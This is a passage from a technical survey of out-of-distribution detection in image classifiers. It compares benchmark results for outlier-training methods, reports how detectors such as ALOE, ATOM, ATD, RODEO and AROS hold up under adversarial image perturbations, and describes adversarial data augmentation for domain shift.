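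OpenOOD's website, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), has six leaderboards covering more than 35 methods and combinations of them. Four correspond to the ID datasets, and the other two add covariate-shifted images to the ID data for ImageNet and ImageNet-200. In June 2026 the latest release was still v1.5, according to GitPedia's *OpenOOD* (2026), an automatic copy of the project's description. Researchers can submit results for their own methods, which must be tested on the same images but may have been tuned more carefully than the older methods they are compared with.

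### Results under one protocol

The table gives AUROC in percent, with the standard deviation over three training runs. The first two rows use the same ordinary networks. VOS samples outliers from a Gaussian fitted to each class's features, and outlier exposure uses the real outliers described above.

| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
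|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 88.0 ± 0.3 | 90.7 ± 0.4 | 80.3 ± 0.1 | 77.8 ± 0.4 | 83.3 ± 0.1 | 90.1 ± 0.1 |
| Energy score | 87.6 ± 0.5 | 91.2 ± 0.9 | 80.9 ± 0.1 | 79.8 ± 0.6 | 82.5 ± 0.1 | 90.9 ± 0.2 |
| VOS (generated) | 87.7 ± 0.5 | 90.8 ± 0.9 | 80.9 ± 0.3 | 81.3 ± 0.1 | 82.5 ± 0.1 | 91.0 ± 0.3 |
| Outlier exposure (real) | 94.8 ± 0.2 | 96.0 ± 0.1 | 88.3 ± 0.1 | 81.4 ± 1.5 | 84.8 ± 0.2 | 89.0 ± 0.2 |

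VOS trains a network to separate energies, so the fair baseline is the energy score of a network trained without outliers. VOS is clearly better only on far outliers for CIFAR-100, where it gains 1.5 points. In the other five columns, the difference is no larger than the spread between runs. Its classification accuracy is within one point of ordinary training on all three datasets.

Training on real outliers raised near-OOD AUROC over the energy score by about 7 points on both CIFAR datasets and by 2 points on ImageNet-200, but it lowered far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-200 by almost 2 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that real outliers help mainly when they resemble the test outliers. The near-OOD result for CIFAR-100 is an average over CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and the training outliers closely resemble Tiny ImageNet. If detection on Tiny ImageNet were perfect, an AUROC of only 76.6% on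 CIFAR-10 would give an average of 88.3%.

Training on real outliers does not guarantee better detection. On near-OOD detection for CIFAR-100, two other methods that train on the same real outliers scored 77.1% and 78.0%, lower than an ordinary network using maximum softmax probability.

NPOS, which samples outliers around isolated training examples, has more mixed results than VOS. On near OOD, it did worse than an ordinary network that scores inputs by their distance to the nearest training features, on both CIFAR-10 (89.8% against 90.6%) and ImageNet-200 (79.4% against 81.6%). On far OOD for ImageNet-200, it did better (94.5% against 93.2%), by much more than the spread between runs.

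Training without outliers can match even that result. AugMix trains the network on blends of clean and distorted images that keep their original labels, and ASH is a scoring method that removes a large part of a late layer's activity before computing the outputs. Together they reached 94.7% on far OOD and 82.9% on near OOD for ImageNet-200. On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm, which also uses no outliers and fixes the length of the output vector during training, reached 96.7% on far OOD and 92.3% on near OOD.

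OpenOOD v1.5 has no full-ImageNet results for VOS, NPOS or outlier exposure. The researchers lacked the computing power for VOS and NPOS, and for outlier exposure they had trouble finding real training outliers that did not overlap with the test sets. Scores applied to ordinarily trained networks gave the best results on the full ImageNet. ASH reached 78.2% on near OOD and 95.7% on far OOD, and adding AugMix raised these to 82.2% and 96.1%.

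### Do other comparisons agree?

Regmi, and separately Li and Zhang, also tested many older methods under common rules. Both papers promote a new method, but they are a useful check on how the older ones compare. Their CIFAR tests share four far-OOD collections with OpenOOD, and each paper adds one more.

VOS beat the energy score on CIFAR-100 in both tests, by 0.6 points in Regmi's and 3.1 in Li and Zhang's. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.4 points better in Regmi's test and 0.4 points worse in Li and Zhang's, well within the spread. Li and Zhang gave VOS an advantage by training its network for 20 more epochs than the network used for the energy score, so some of the 3.1 points may come from the extra training.

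Much of the instability of VOS may come from the energy score. In their results on CIFAR-10, the energy score had a standard deviation of 14 points in FPR95 even without any outliers, compared with 21 for VOS.

For NPOS, the closest comparison without outliers is CIDER, which also pulls each class's features together. The table gives AUROC on CIFAR in percent.

| Test | CIFAR-10, CIDER | CIFAR-10, NPOS | CIFAR-100, CIDER | CIFAR-100, NPOS |
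|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOOD v1.5, near | 90.7 ± 0.2 | 89.8 ± 0.3 | 73.1 ± 0.4 | 78.4 ± 0.4 |
| Regmi, mostly far | 94.5 ± 1.2 | 93.5 ± 0.2 | 77.2 ± 0.9 | 84.1 ± 1.0 |
| Li and Zhang, mostly far | 95.8 ± 0.4 | 96.6 ± 0.3 | 81.8 ± 1.0 | 81.0 ± 1.0 |

In both OpenOOD's and Regmi's tests, NPOS does much better than CIDER on CIFAR-100 and slightly worse on CIFAR-10. Li and Zhang found the reverse, with small differences. They fine-tuned networks that had already learned the task, while the networks in the other two tests were trained from scratch. One possible explanation is that NPOS makes up for poor features on CIFAR-100 but helps less when the features are already good. CIDER scores several points higher with the fine-tuned networks, which supports this explanation, but the networks also differ in size.

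Li and Zhang's results on the full ImageNet fill part of the gap in OpenOOD. VOS reached an AUROC of 87.9%, CIDER 84.9% and NPOS 83.5%. NPOS also had a classification accuracy of only 69.9%, compared with 76.3% for VOS.

Generated images improved detection more than sampled features did in Regmi's test on 100 ImageNet classes. With the energy score, average AUROC was 87.2% without outliers, 88.7% with VOS's sampled features and 90.4% with Dream-OOD's diffusion images. But SCALE, a different score, reached 92.4% on an ordinarily trained network, so changing the score improved detection more than adding generated images and avoided many hours of image generation.

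### Why papers disagree

Training on outliers can appear to improve detection when the gain comes from using a different score. In Regmi's aircraft test, VOS reached 85.4% AUROC, almost five points more than an ordinary network scored by maximum softmax probability. But the same ordinary network reached 85.8% when scored by energy, so the outliers added nothing measurable. On cars, VOS did slightly worse than the ordinary network with either score.

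Some test sets are also too easy. OpenOOD v1.5 excludes resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet because resizing left obvious artefacts, so a detector can flag the images by their artefacts rather than their unfamiliar objects. Botschen and colleagues included such images in their tests of Adversarial Outlier Exposure. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) still used the resized LSUN images to test a method that treats background features as outliers. Zhang and colleagues charted the test sets of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice.

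Tuning on outliers that resemble the test outliers can have a larger effect. OpenGAN's original AUROC of 97.3% on CIFAR-10 came from a discriminator selected with outliers from the test classes. In OpenOOD, where the tuning and test classes are different, OpenGAN averaged 53.7% on near OOD and 54.6% on far OOD, with standard deviations of 8 and 16 points. The tasks and networks also differ, so tuning may not explain the whole drop.

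OpenOOD does not completely remove this advantage. Its tuning outliers for CIFAR come from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes, and the remaining classes form one of the test sets. For ImageNet, both tuning and test images come from the OpenImage-O dataset. The classes or pictures differ, but the style is the same, so a method with many settings to tune may still benefit.

Training schedules differ too. In the original NPOS test on CIFAR-10, NPOS trained for five times as long as the ordinary networks, whereas Li and Zhang fine-tuned VOS and NPOS for the same length of time. OpenOOD standardises the data more strictly than the training, because it keeps a method's official settings where possible.

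Overlap between training and test outliers can also be hidden inside a pretrained component, such as Dream-OOD's diffusion model.

### Large pretrained models as detectors

A large model trained on varied images has learned features for many things outside a classifier's list of classes, which might make generated outliers less necessary. Lu and colleagues treat detection with such models as a separate category, partly because the meaning of "out-of-distribution" changes. Few objects are entirely new to a model trained on the web, so detection in practice means deciding whether an input belongs to one of the listed classes.

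Zhang and colleagues tested two such models as detectors on ImageNet, comparing them with an ordinary network of the same size. CLIP, which learned from images and captions, classified images by comparing them with the class names. It detected far OOD images much better than the ordinary network, but its results on near OOD were mixed. DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and the researchers trained only a linear classifier on its features. It detected OOD images better than the ordinary network in every test and also classified ID images more accurately.

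The benefit probably comes from the pretraining rather than the newer architectures. Vision transformers trained only on ImageNet were no better overall at detection than ResNet-50, although they classified about 81% of images correctly, compared with its 76%.

Li and colleagues measured how much error remains in larger models. Their near-OOD test, ImageNet-OOD, contains pictures of classes outside ImageNet's standard 1,000. The table gives FPR95 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and the largest version of DINOv2.

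| Test outliers | Score | ResNet-50 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | Maximum softmax | 77.4% | 56.2% |
| ImageNet-OOD | Largest output | 80.4% | 44.8% |
| Textures | Maximum softmax | 66.2% | 48.0% |
| Textures | Largest output | 54.4% | 34.4% |

These are large improvements, but DINOv2 still accepted almost half of the unfamiliar objects in ImageNet-OOD, even with the better score.

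Pretraining can also expose a model to the test classes. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found a jump in AUROC on ImageNet-OOD among those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the test images come, while accuracy on the known classes hardly changed. As with training on real outliers that overlap with the test set, a pretrained detector's score may overstate how well it handles classes absent from its pretraining.

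None of these tests shows whether generated outliers still help a strong pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues did not fine-tune CLIP or DINOv2, and Li and colleagues tried outlier exposure only on a small network. The closest evidence is the NPOS experiment that fine-tuned CLIP, where nearest-neighbour sampling gave a lower FPR95 than Gaussian sampling. This suggests the choice of outliers can matter even with pretrained features, but the experiment did not measure the gain over fine-tuning without outliers. Measuring that gain would require fine-tuning the same pretrained model for equally long with and without generated outliers, and using the same score for both.

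### The argument that classifiers answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that better scores or larger models cannot fully solve the problem. A detector should estimate whether an input comes from a different distribution, but scores computed from a classifier instead measure whether the input's features are unusual or its label is uncertain.

They illustrate the problem with features by training a network on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly, but the Mahalanobis distance between features detected dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Training didn't require the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so it gave them nearly the same features.

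Li and colleagues estimated the best possible result on ImageNet by training a linear classifier on the features of in-distribution images and the test outliers. On ImageNet-OOD, its error was still above 5% with features from the largest DINOv2 model. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a curved boundary might separate features that a linear one cannot. But a detector without access to the test outliers would normally do worse than this classifier.

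Irrelevant features can also obscure useful ones. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and wildlife photographs. ID data alone are therefore not enough to determine which differences will matter.

Scores based on uncertainty fail in a different way. An in-distribution photograph that contains two known objects may leave a classifier uncertain which label to choose. When Li and colleagues used such scores to separate ImageNet photographs of this kind from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 60%. Conversely, networks were as confident about pictures of stripes as about ordinary ImageNet images, so the scores detected stripes at close to chance.

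Modelling the density of the ID data does not solve the problem either. In one of their examples, ID values and outliers follow Gaussians with means of 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ID density ranks values by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Treating larger values as more unusual gives 92.1%, because this rule uses the direction of the outliers, which a detector cannot learn from ID data alone.

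### Does the argument apply to networks trained on outliers?

Part of the argument applies to generated outliers, depending on the kind of outlier and what the network should output for it. The point about missing features applies strongly to VOS and NPOS, because their sampled vectors bypass the earlier layers. Generated images can lead those layers to learn new features, but they help the network tell dogs from cats only if the images differ from cats in some of the same ways that dogs do.

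Even after outlier exposure, a detector that uses maximum class probability can confuse uncertainty about an input's class with uncertainty about whether it is an outlier. With ten classes, Bitterwolf and colleagues' formula for an ideal network gives a maximum probability of 0.5 to a real ID image that could equally be a cat or a dog. Another input has a 50% chance of being an outlier but would certainly be a cat if it were ID. Its maximum probability is 0.5 + 0.5/10, or 0.55, so the detector ranks it as more normal than the real image. A reject class avoids this mistake because its ideal probability is 0 for the first input and 0.5 for the second.

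That formula is also a partial reply to the critique by Li and colleagues, who call for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. An ideal network with a reject class estimates that probability, but only for the distribution of its training outliers. This limitation appeared in their own experiment, where a network with a reject class had trained on cups and skyscrapers and could not reliably reject hamsters.

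Li and colleagues' outlier-training experiments all use real outliers, so they do not directly test generated ones. They also do not rule out practical gains, since outlier exposure improved detection on most of their semantic-shift tests. The OpenOOD results are consistent with this. Real outliers helped most where they resembled the test data, while VOS, which cannot train the earlier layers to recognize unfamiliar objects, barely improved near-OOD detection.

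## Does the training protect a detector against deliberate attack?

Training on generated outliers alone gives a detector almost no protection against deliberate attack. The detectors that resist best also use explicit adversarial training.

An attacker can make a small change to an outlier so that it passes as normal, or to a normal input so that it looks like an outlier. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both with a system that reads road signs. If an altered mailbox gets past the detector, the classifier may label it a stop sign. If the detector rejects an altered stop sign, the car may fail to stop.

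The attack is usually PGD aimed at the detector's score. When the score depends on class probabilities, the attack makes them more even for an ID image and more lopsided for an outlier. The attacker needs the network's weights to compute the gradients.

Fooling the classifier is a different task from fooling the detector. Chen, Li and colleagues changed each pixel value in CIFAR-10 images by at most one brightness level to make a classifier mislabel them. Nine detectors, each set to flag 5% of ordinary images, flagged only 4% to 13% of the altered ones.

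Outlier exposure fails badly when the attack targets the detector. In the *ATOM* experiments on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues found that attacking the outliers raised its FPR95 from 3.66% to 99.94% and lowered its AUROC from 98.8% to 0.3%. At that AUROC, the detector almost always scores an attacked outlier as more normal than a real CIFAR-10 image.

### Attacking the outliers during training

Chen, Li and colleagues proposed ALOE, a method that attacks both the ID images and a set of real outliers during training. They compared it with simpler versions on CIFAR-10. In the attacked test, they allowed changes of one brightness level to both ID images and outliers.

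| Training | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | FPR95, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 98.5% | 25.1% | 100.0% |
| Attacked ID images, no outliers | 87.2% | 66.7% | 98.4% |
| Attacked ID images, unaltered outliers | 97.8% | 78.4% | 88.9% |
| ALOE | 98.3% | 91.3% | 54.0% |

Training on attacked outliers as well as attacked ID images clearly helped, although ALOE still accepted more than half of the attacked outliers. RATIO, a related method, uses the same objective with an ℓ2 bound.

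ATOM attacks only outliers. For each batch, it selects hard real outliers, attacks half of them, and assigns all of them, attacked or not, to a reject class. Chen and colleagues tested the selection and the attack separately, and the table gives the FPR95 on CIFAR-10. In the corruption test, they made 75 distorted versions of each outlier, with blur, noise and similar effects, and used the one the detector scored as most normal.

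| Training outliers | No attack | Worst corruption | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, unaltered (outlier exposure) | 3.7% | 56.3% | 99.9% |
| Hard, unaltered | 1.9% | 30.6% | 99.9% |
| Random, attacked | 2.7% | 42.3% | 44.3% |
| Hard, attacked (ATOM) | 1.7% | 25.3% | 20.6% |

Hard outliers gave no protection against the attack unless they were also attacked during training. They seemed to help against corruption, though the first row is also the only one without a reject class. Once training included the attack, selecting hard outliers lowered FPR95 from 44.3% to 20.6%. These outliers were real rather than generated, but the result is still evidence against the idea that training on hard samples is enough to make a detector robust.

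### A stronger test

Azizmalayeri and colleagues argued that earlier tests had made defences look stronger than they were. Some tests attacked the classifier instead of the detector, some allowed only tiny changes to the images, and some left the ID images unchanged.

How well a defence works depends heavily on what the attack targets. OSAD, a defence that adds denoising layers to the network, had an AUROC of 81.3% when the attack on ID images targeted its classifier, but only 54.4% when the attack targeted the detection score.

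Azizmalayeri and colleagues therefore attacked the whole detector with PGD, using an ℓ∞ bound of 8 brightness levels. The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10, averaged over eight outlier collections. Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) is a version of explicit adversarial training that loses less accuracy on unattacked images. OpenMax is a score that adjusts the class probabilities to allow for unknown classes. The Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD) is the researchers' own method.

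| Detector | No attack | ID attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| OpenGAN, on features | 97.1% | 47.3% | 42.5% | 26.6% |
| ALOE, maximum softmax | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| HAT, OpenMax | 82.1% | 61.3% | 64.8% | 41.5% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

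When the attack changed both in-distribution inputs and outliers, every earlier method had an AUROC below 50%. A detector that gave every input the same score would have done better, because it gets 50% with or without an attack. ATOM scored only 44.7% even when the attack changed just the outliers, which is the case it trains for. Its own paper reports 88.9% for that case, although the two tests used partly different outlier collections.

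The two-sided test is severe because the attacker alters both an ID image and an outlier, which effectively doubles the allowed change. Azizmalayeri and colleagues acknowledge that attacking one side at a time is more realistic, and several earlier defences stayed above chance under one-sided attacks. Scores also depend on how large a change is allowed. With changes limited to 4 brightness levels, HAT with OpenMax scored 63.3% in the two-sided test and ATD scored 88.3%.

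### The Adversarially Trained Discriminator

ATD builds on OpenGAN and also generates features instead of images. A network *h*, which the researchers first train with HAT, turns images into features. The discriminator *D* then estimates the probability that the features come from an ID image:

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[\log \min_{\delta} D(h(x+\delta))\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[\log\left(1-\max_{\delta} D(h(x'+\delta))\right)\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1-D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

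Each change δ stays within the bound ε. In the first term, the attack changes ID images to make them look like outliers, and in the second, it changes real outliers (photographs of food) to make them look normal. The third term uses the generator's features without any attack. The weight α is 0.5, so real and generated outliers count equally. The method also uses real images of house numbers to select the best discriminator during training.

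The researchers do not attack the generated features because they expect these features to be adversarial already. In their two-dimensional experiment, attacking the generated points gave no protection, but attacking the ID points pushed the decision boundary outwards, which protects ID inputs. When the ID points and real outliers were already being attacked, also attacking the generated points did not change the boundary.

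The generated points in that experiment were random, so a second test on CIFAR-10 is more informative. In a version of ATD that generates images instead of features, attacking the generated images lowered the two-sided AUROC from 56.0% to 54.6%. The attack therefore seems unnecessary, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

ATD did worse on harder data. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 87.7% without an attack, 73.4% when the in-distribution images were attacked, 73.9% when the outliers were attacked and 55.3% when both were attacked.

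### What generated outliers contribute without an attack

OpenGAN is a fairly direct test of whether training on generated outliers works as implicit adversarial training, because its generator learns to fool the detector and its training includes no adversarial attacks. When the version that uses features was attacked, its AUROC fell below chance, whether the attack altered the in-distribution or the out-of-distribution inputs. The AUROC of a version that generates images fell from 81.8% to below 1%.

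VOS uses only generated outliers in training. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) tested it on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the outliers, in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*. A two-sided attack lowered its AUROC from 87.9% to 4.2%.

Removing parts of ATD shows where its protection comes from:

| Version of ATD | No attack | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|
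| Full method | 94.3% | 69.3% |
| No attacks while training the discriminator | 94.7% | 51.1% |
| Features from ordinary training | 70.6% | 2.9% |

Most of the protection depends on the HAT features. With ordinary features, ATD collapsed under attack even though its discriminator was trained against attacks. The version whose discriminator was not attacked during training reached 51.1%, about ten points more than the best HAT detector without outliers. Some of that gain may come from the generated features, but this version also used real food photographs and a different kind of detector. Azizmalayeri and colleagues did not test ATD without its generator, so the generator's contribution is unknown.

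The weak protection is what one would expect if a generator, unlike PGD, does not search around its samples for the worst nearby input.

### RODEO: better outliers for explicit training

Generated outliers can be more useful as starting points for an explicit attack. *RODEO* makes them in four steps:

1. Find words related to each class name, such as "nail" for "screw", and add descriptions of damage, such as "broken screw".
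2. Add noise to an ID image, then use a diffusion model to remove the noise while steering the image towards one of these descriptions.
3. Discard the result if CLIP finds it too similar to the original class.
4. Train a classifier with a reject class, using PGD to attack both the ID images and the generated ones.

The added noise corresponds to 30% to 60% of the full diffusion process. More noise makes the pictures more varied but less like the originals. The generator needs no collected outliers, but it relies on models trained on 67 million images.

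The paper compares outlier sources under the same adversarial training, with the detector learning one normal class at a time. The averages cover CIFAR-10, digits, clothing, industrial parts, head scans and COVID-19 X-rays. The two-sided attack used up to 1,000 steps and could change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels in small images and 2 in large ones.

| Training outliers | Average, no attack | Average, attacked | CIFAR-10, attacked |
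|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 54.8% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Dream-OOD images | 62.4% | 22.7% | 24.7% |
| Images from a pretrained GAN | 64.2% | 29.4% | 38.0% |
| Real ImageNet photographs | 76.6% | 36.5% | 69.3% |
| RODEO images | 85.1% | 65.6% | 70.2% |

On CIFAR-10, training on RODEO's images was barely better than training on real photographs. The images helped much more on data unlike ordinary photographs, such as head scans, where the AUROC under attack was 68.6% with RODEO's images and 1.3% with ImageNet photographs. Generated outliers therefore seem most useful where suitable real ones are scarce.

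RODEO still failed on some tasks, such as the industrial parts, where outliers are small defects. Its AUROC there was only 14.9% under attack. In ordinary OOD detection on CIFAR-10, it averaged 93.2% without an attack and 69.5% with one, almost the same as ATD's 94.3% and 69.1%. On CIFAR-100, it led ATD more clearly under attack, 64.7% to 54.8%.

### Why closeness matters under attack

Mirzaei and Mathis give a one-dimensional example of why training outliers should lie near the ID data. ID values run from 0 to *a* − ε, so an attack of size ε can raise them to *a*. Test outliers start at *a* + ε, so an attack can lower them to *a*. The detector can withstand every such attack only if its threshold is at *a*.

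The detector does not know where the real outliers begin. It trains on pseudo-outliers that start at *a* + *r*, which an attack can lower to *a* + *r* − ε. A threshold *k* therefore fits the attacked training data whenever

$$a \le k \le a + r - \varepsilon$$

In an example with *a* = 10 and ε = 1, ID data runs from 0 to 9 and real outliers are spread evenly from 11 to 20. If the pseudo-outliers start at 11, then *r* = 1 and the only threshold that fits is 10, which is correct. If they start at 14, then *r* = 4 and any threshold from 10 to 13 fits. With a threshold of 13, an attacker can get every real outlier below 14 accepted, which is a third of the real outliers.

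Without attacks, any threshold from 9 to 11 separates the ID data from the real outliers. An attack reduces that range to a single point, so a loose boundary causes more errors.

Pseudo-outliers less than 2ε from the ID data again create conflicting targets. If they started at 10.5, for example, no threshold would work. In more than one dimension, the outliers also have to surround the data. *RODEO* gives a simple Gaussian model in which training with outliers in only one direction leaves a worst-case error of 50%, while outliers in every direction can reduce it to zero.

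### AROS: making small disturbances die out

Mirzaei and Mathis's own method, AROS, generates outliers in feature space but does not attack them. It starts with a classifier given explicit adversarial training on ID images. It fits a Gaussian to each class's features, much as VOS does, and keeps samples less likely than 99.9% of the training examples. The detector then learns to separate these samples from real ID features.

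Its protection is supposed to come from a neural ordinary differential equation, a layer that moves a feature vector *z* continuously according to

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = g(z)$$

An equilibrium is a point where *g*(*z*) = 0, so a vector placed there does not move. It is stable if nearby vectors return to it. For example, if *g*(*z*) = −(*z* − *z*\*), a vector's distance from *z*\* is multiplied by *e*<sup>−5</sup>, or about 0.007, over the five units of time that AROS uses. Most of a small disturbance would then disappear before the final layer computes the score.

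The training loss encourages the ID features and the generated outliers to lie near stable equilibria by keeping *g* small at these points and favouring derivatives that make disturbances shrink. As printed, one of these terms has the wrong sign, possibly a misprint, and would favour growing disturbances. An orthogonal final layer is meant to keep the equilibria of the two groups far apart.

The stability theory applies only near an equilibrium. A bounded change to an image can still move its features a long way, perhaps far enough for the layer to carry them towards the wrong group.

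With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, CIFAR-100 as the outliers and a two-sided attack of 8 brightness levels, AROS had an AUROC of 80.1%, RODEO 37.8% and ATD 37.1%. RODEO and ATD scored much higher in their own tests, which averaged over outliers that were mostly easier to recognise. On scene photographs from LSUN, RODEO did slightly better than AROS under attack, 85.1% to 82.4%.

AROS is still far from a reliable filter. In the CIFAR-100 test, its FPR95 was 39.3% without an attack and 45.2% with one. Training takes about 30 hours for CIFAR-10 and 430 hours for ImageNet on one workstation graphics card.

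Mirzaei and Mathis changed one part of AROS at a time. These AUROC figures are for the same CIFAR-10 test:

| Version | No attack | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Full AROS | 88.2% | 80.1% |
| No stability terms in the loss | 81.4% | 17.6% |
| Features from ordinary training | 90.1% | 56.7% |
| Ordinary final layer | 85.6% | 67.3% |
| Random noise as the outliers | 85.3% | 76.5% |
| Real food photographs added | 90.4% | 81.6% |

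Without the stability terms, generated outliers and adversarially trained features gave an AUROC of only 17.6% under attack. An adversarially trained classifier with no outliers reached 16.0% with the maximum softmax probability and 27.8% with OpenMax. SODEF, an earlier classifier with similar stability constraints, reached 65.3% without outliers. The stability constraints therefore seem to account for most of AROS's resistance to attack.

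Careful placement of the outliers helped less. Fitting them to the classes instead of using random noise added 3.6 points in this test, 8.3 points on house numbers and 1.8 points on textures with ImageNet as the ID data. Outliers that overlapped the ID data did more harm. When AROS kept every sample that was less likely than half of the training examples, the AUROC under attack fell to 53.0%.

### Could a stronger attack succeed?

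Any one attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error. The results for ALOE and ATOM show how much a new test can change a detector's measured robustness. The high scores for RODEO and AROS come from attacks that the methods' own developers ran.

AROS needs careful testing because a layer that suppresses disturbances can also suppress the gradients that PGD follows. An attack might then fail because the gradients are poor, not because the detector is robust. The versions with and without stability terms both start from adversarially trained features, so an attacker should be able to shift those features about equally far in each. The gap between 17.6% and 80.1% must therefore come from the later layers, which may be more robust or just harder to attack with gradients.

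Mirzaei and Mathis also tried AutoAttack, which combines different attacks and lowered the AUROC to 78.9%, and an adaptive version, which lowered it to 76.4%. Three other attacks craft changes on another model and transfer them to AROS, so they do not depend on AROS's gradients. With a bound of 16 brightness levels, these left the AUROC between 82.3% and 84.7%, while direct PGD lowered it to 70.3%. If AROS's gradients were useless to an attacker, one would expect the transferred attacks to lower the AUROC more than PGD does.

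AutoAttack is also less thorough on detectors than on classifiers. *RODEO* notes that one of AutoAttack's loss functions needs at least three outputs, so it does not work on a detection score. The same problem should affect AROS, whose final layer has two outputs.

Certified detectors avoid this uncertainty because they have a proven limit on how much any allowed change to an input can alter the score. One technique computes the lowest and highest values each layer can produce across all allowed changes. Azizmalayeri and colleagues report that such methods could not yet compete with adversarially trained detectors when an attack could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels.

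## Does adversarial generation improve accuracy on shifted data?

Adversarial generation often improves accuracy on shifted data, provided each generated sample keeps its correct label. The gains vary widely with the kind of shift, and accuracy falls on some kinds. Training a network to reject pseudo-outliers does not teach it to label shifted inputs.

### Why the label has to stay

Suppose a pet classifier assigns a blurred picture of a dog probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for rabbit. If training treats the picture as an outlier, the target for each class is one third. The loss then raises the dog output with a weight of only 0.03, and it is lowest when all three outputs are equal, so dog never becomes the most likely class. If training keeps the label, the loss raises the dog output with a weight of 0.7 and keeps raising it after dog becomes the most likely class.

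A pseudo-outlier that shows no known class has no correct class whose probability training could raise. In Li and colleagues' experiment, training on real outliers even lowered accuracy on shifted images.

Adversarial data augmentation alters labelled training examples until the current network performs poorly on them, then trains the network on the altered examples with their original labels. Because it keeps the labels, it is closer to explicit adversarial training and does not count as implicit adversarial training in the sense used so far. But it uses a penalty on distance instead of a small fixed bound, so the changes can be large.

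### Searching nearby distributions

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, wanted a network trained on one source of data to work on others it had never seen. They minimise the loss on the worst distribution within reach of the training distribution *P*<sub>0</sub>:

$$\min_\theta\; \sup_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[L(\theta,x,y)\right]$$

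This approach is known as distributionally robust optimisation. *D* is a Wasserstein distance, which DAL also used in its search over outliers, but here each example must keep its label. For a single image, *D* is half the squared distance between its old and new features in the last hidden layer. Adding colour to a grey digit changes most of its pixels but should hardly change its features, so this measure allows large visible changes. In tests on digits, measuring distance between features rather than pixels gave better accuracy on unseen datasets.

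Like DAL, the method replaces the limit ρ with a penalty γ and searches separately for each example, but here γ stays fixed:

$$\max_{x'}\; \left[L(\theta,x',y) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|h(x')-h(x)\|^2\right]$$

where *h* gives the features. Take a single feature, a loss that rises with a slope of 2, and γ = 0.5. Moving the feature by *d* raises the loss by 2*d* and costs 0.25*d*². The difference is largest when the slope of the cost, 0.5*d*, equals 2, so the sample moves by 4. The loss rises by 8 and the penalty takes back 4. With γ = 2, the sample would move by only 1.

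Because real losses are curved, the move is, to a second-order approximation, the slope divided by the difference between γ and the loss's second derivative. A second derivative of 0.25 doubles the move in the example to 8, and at 0.5 or more the penalty no longer limits the move. An image that the network classifies correctly with near certainty hardly moves, because the slope there is close to zero.

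The method trains in rounds:

1. Train the network for 100 steps on the current dataset.
2. Draw examples from the dataset and change the pixels of each in 15 gradient steps that raise the penalised loss.
3. Add the altered images to the dataset with their original labels.

After the last round, the network trains on all the images collected. The method assumes that an altered image still shows its original class if its features stay similar, but it never checks this. A large alteration could turn a 3 into an 8 that is still labeled 3.

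Nobody knows in advance how large the shift will be, so Volpi and colleagues also trained seven networks with values of γ from 1 down to a millionth. For each test input, they used the prediction of the most confident network.

### Digits and street scenes

The digit networks were trained on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. The table gives their accuracy on four other datasets, with γ = 1 and a single network.

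| Test digits | Plain training | One round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 28.3% | 28.4% | 33.5% |
| MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds | 54.8% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
| Computer-generated digits | 40.6% | 41.8% | 44.1% |
| Scanned postal digits | 78.9% | 77.8% | 76.8% |

Four rounds of adversarial generation raised accuracy by 3.5 to 5.2 percentage points on the first three collections, with standard deviations of up to about 3 points. Accuracy fell on the postal digits, which closely resemble MNIST. Volpi and colleagues attribute the drop to training for the worst case, which neglects small shifts.

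The choice of γ had surprisingly little effect. After four rounds, accuracy on the computer-generated digits was 44.3% whether γ was one millionth or 10,000, although in theory these values should move the images by vastly different amounts. The fixed number and size of the search steps may have limited how far the images moved more than the penalty did.

The second task was to label every pixel in computer-generated street scenes. The score, mean intersection over union, is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. Adversarial generation improved networks trained on a highway in all 50 tests on two other places in five conditions. When the training scenes showed the highway at night, it raised the average score from 13.1% to 21.8%. Volpi and colleagues suggest that the network trained without it had become biased towards dark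 scenery. But when the training scenes showed a New York-like city in spring, adversarial generation lowered the average from 20.2% to 17.9%.

### Reaching farther from the training data

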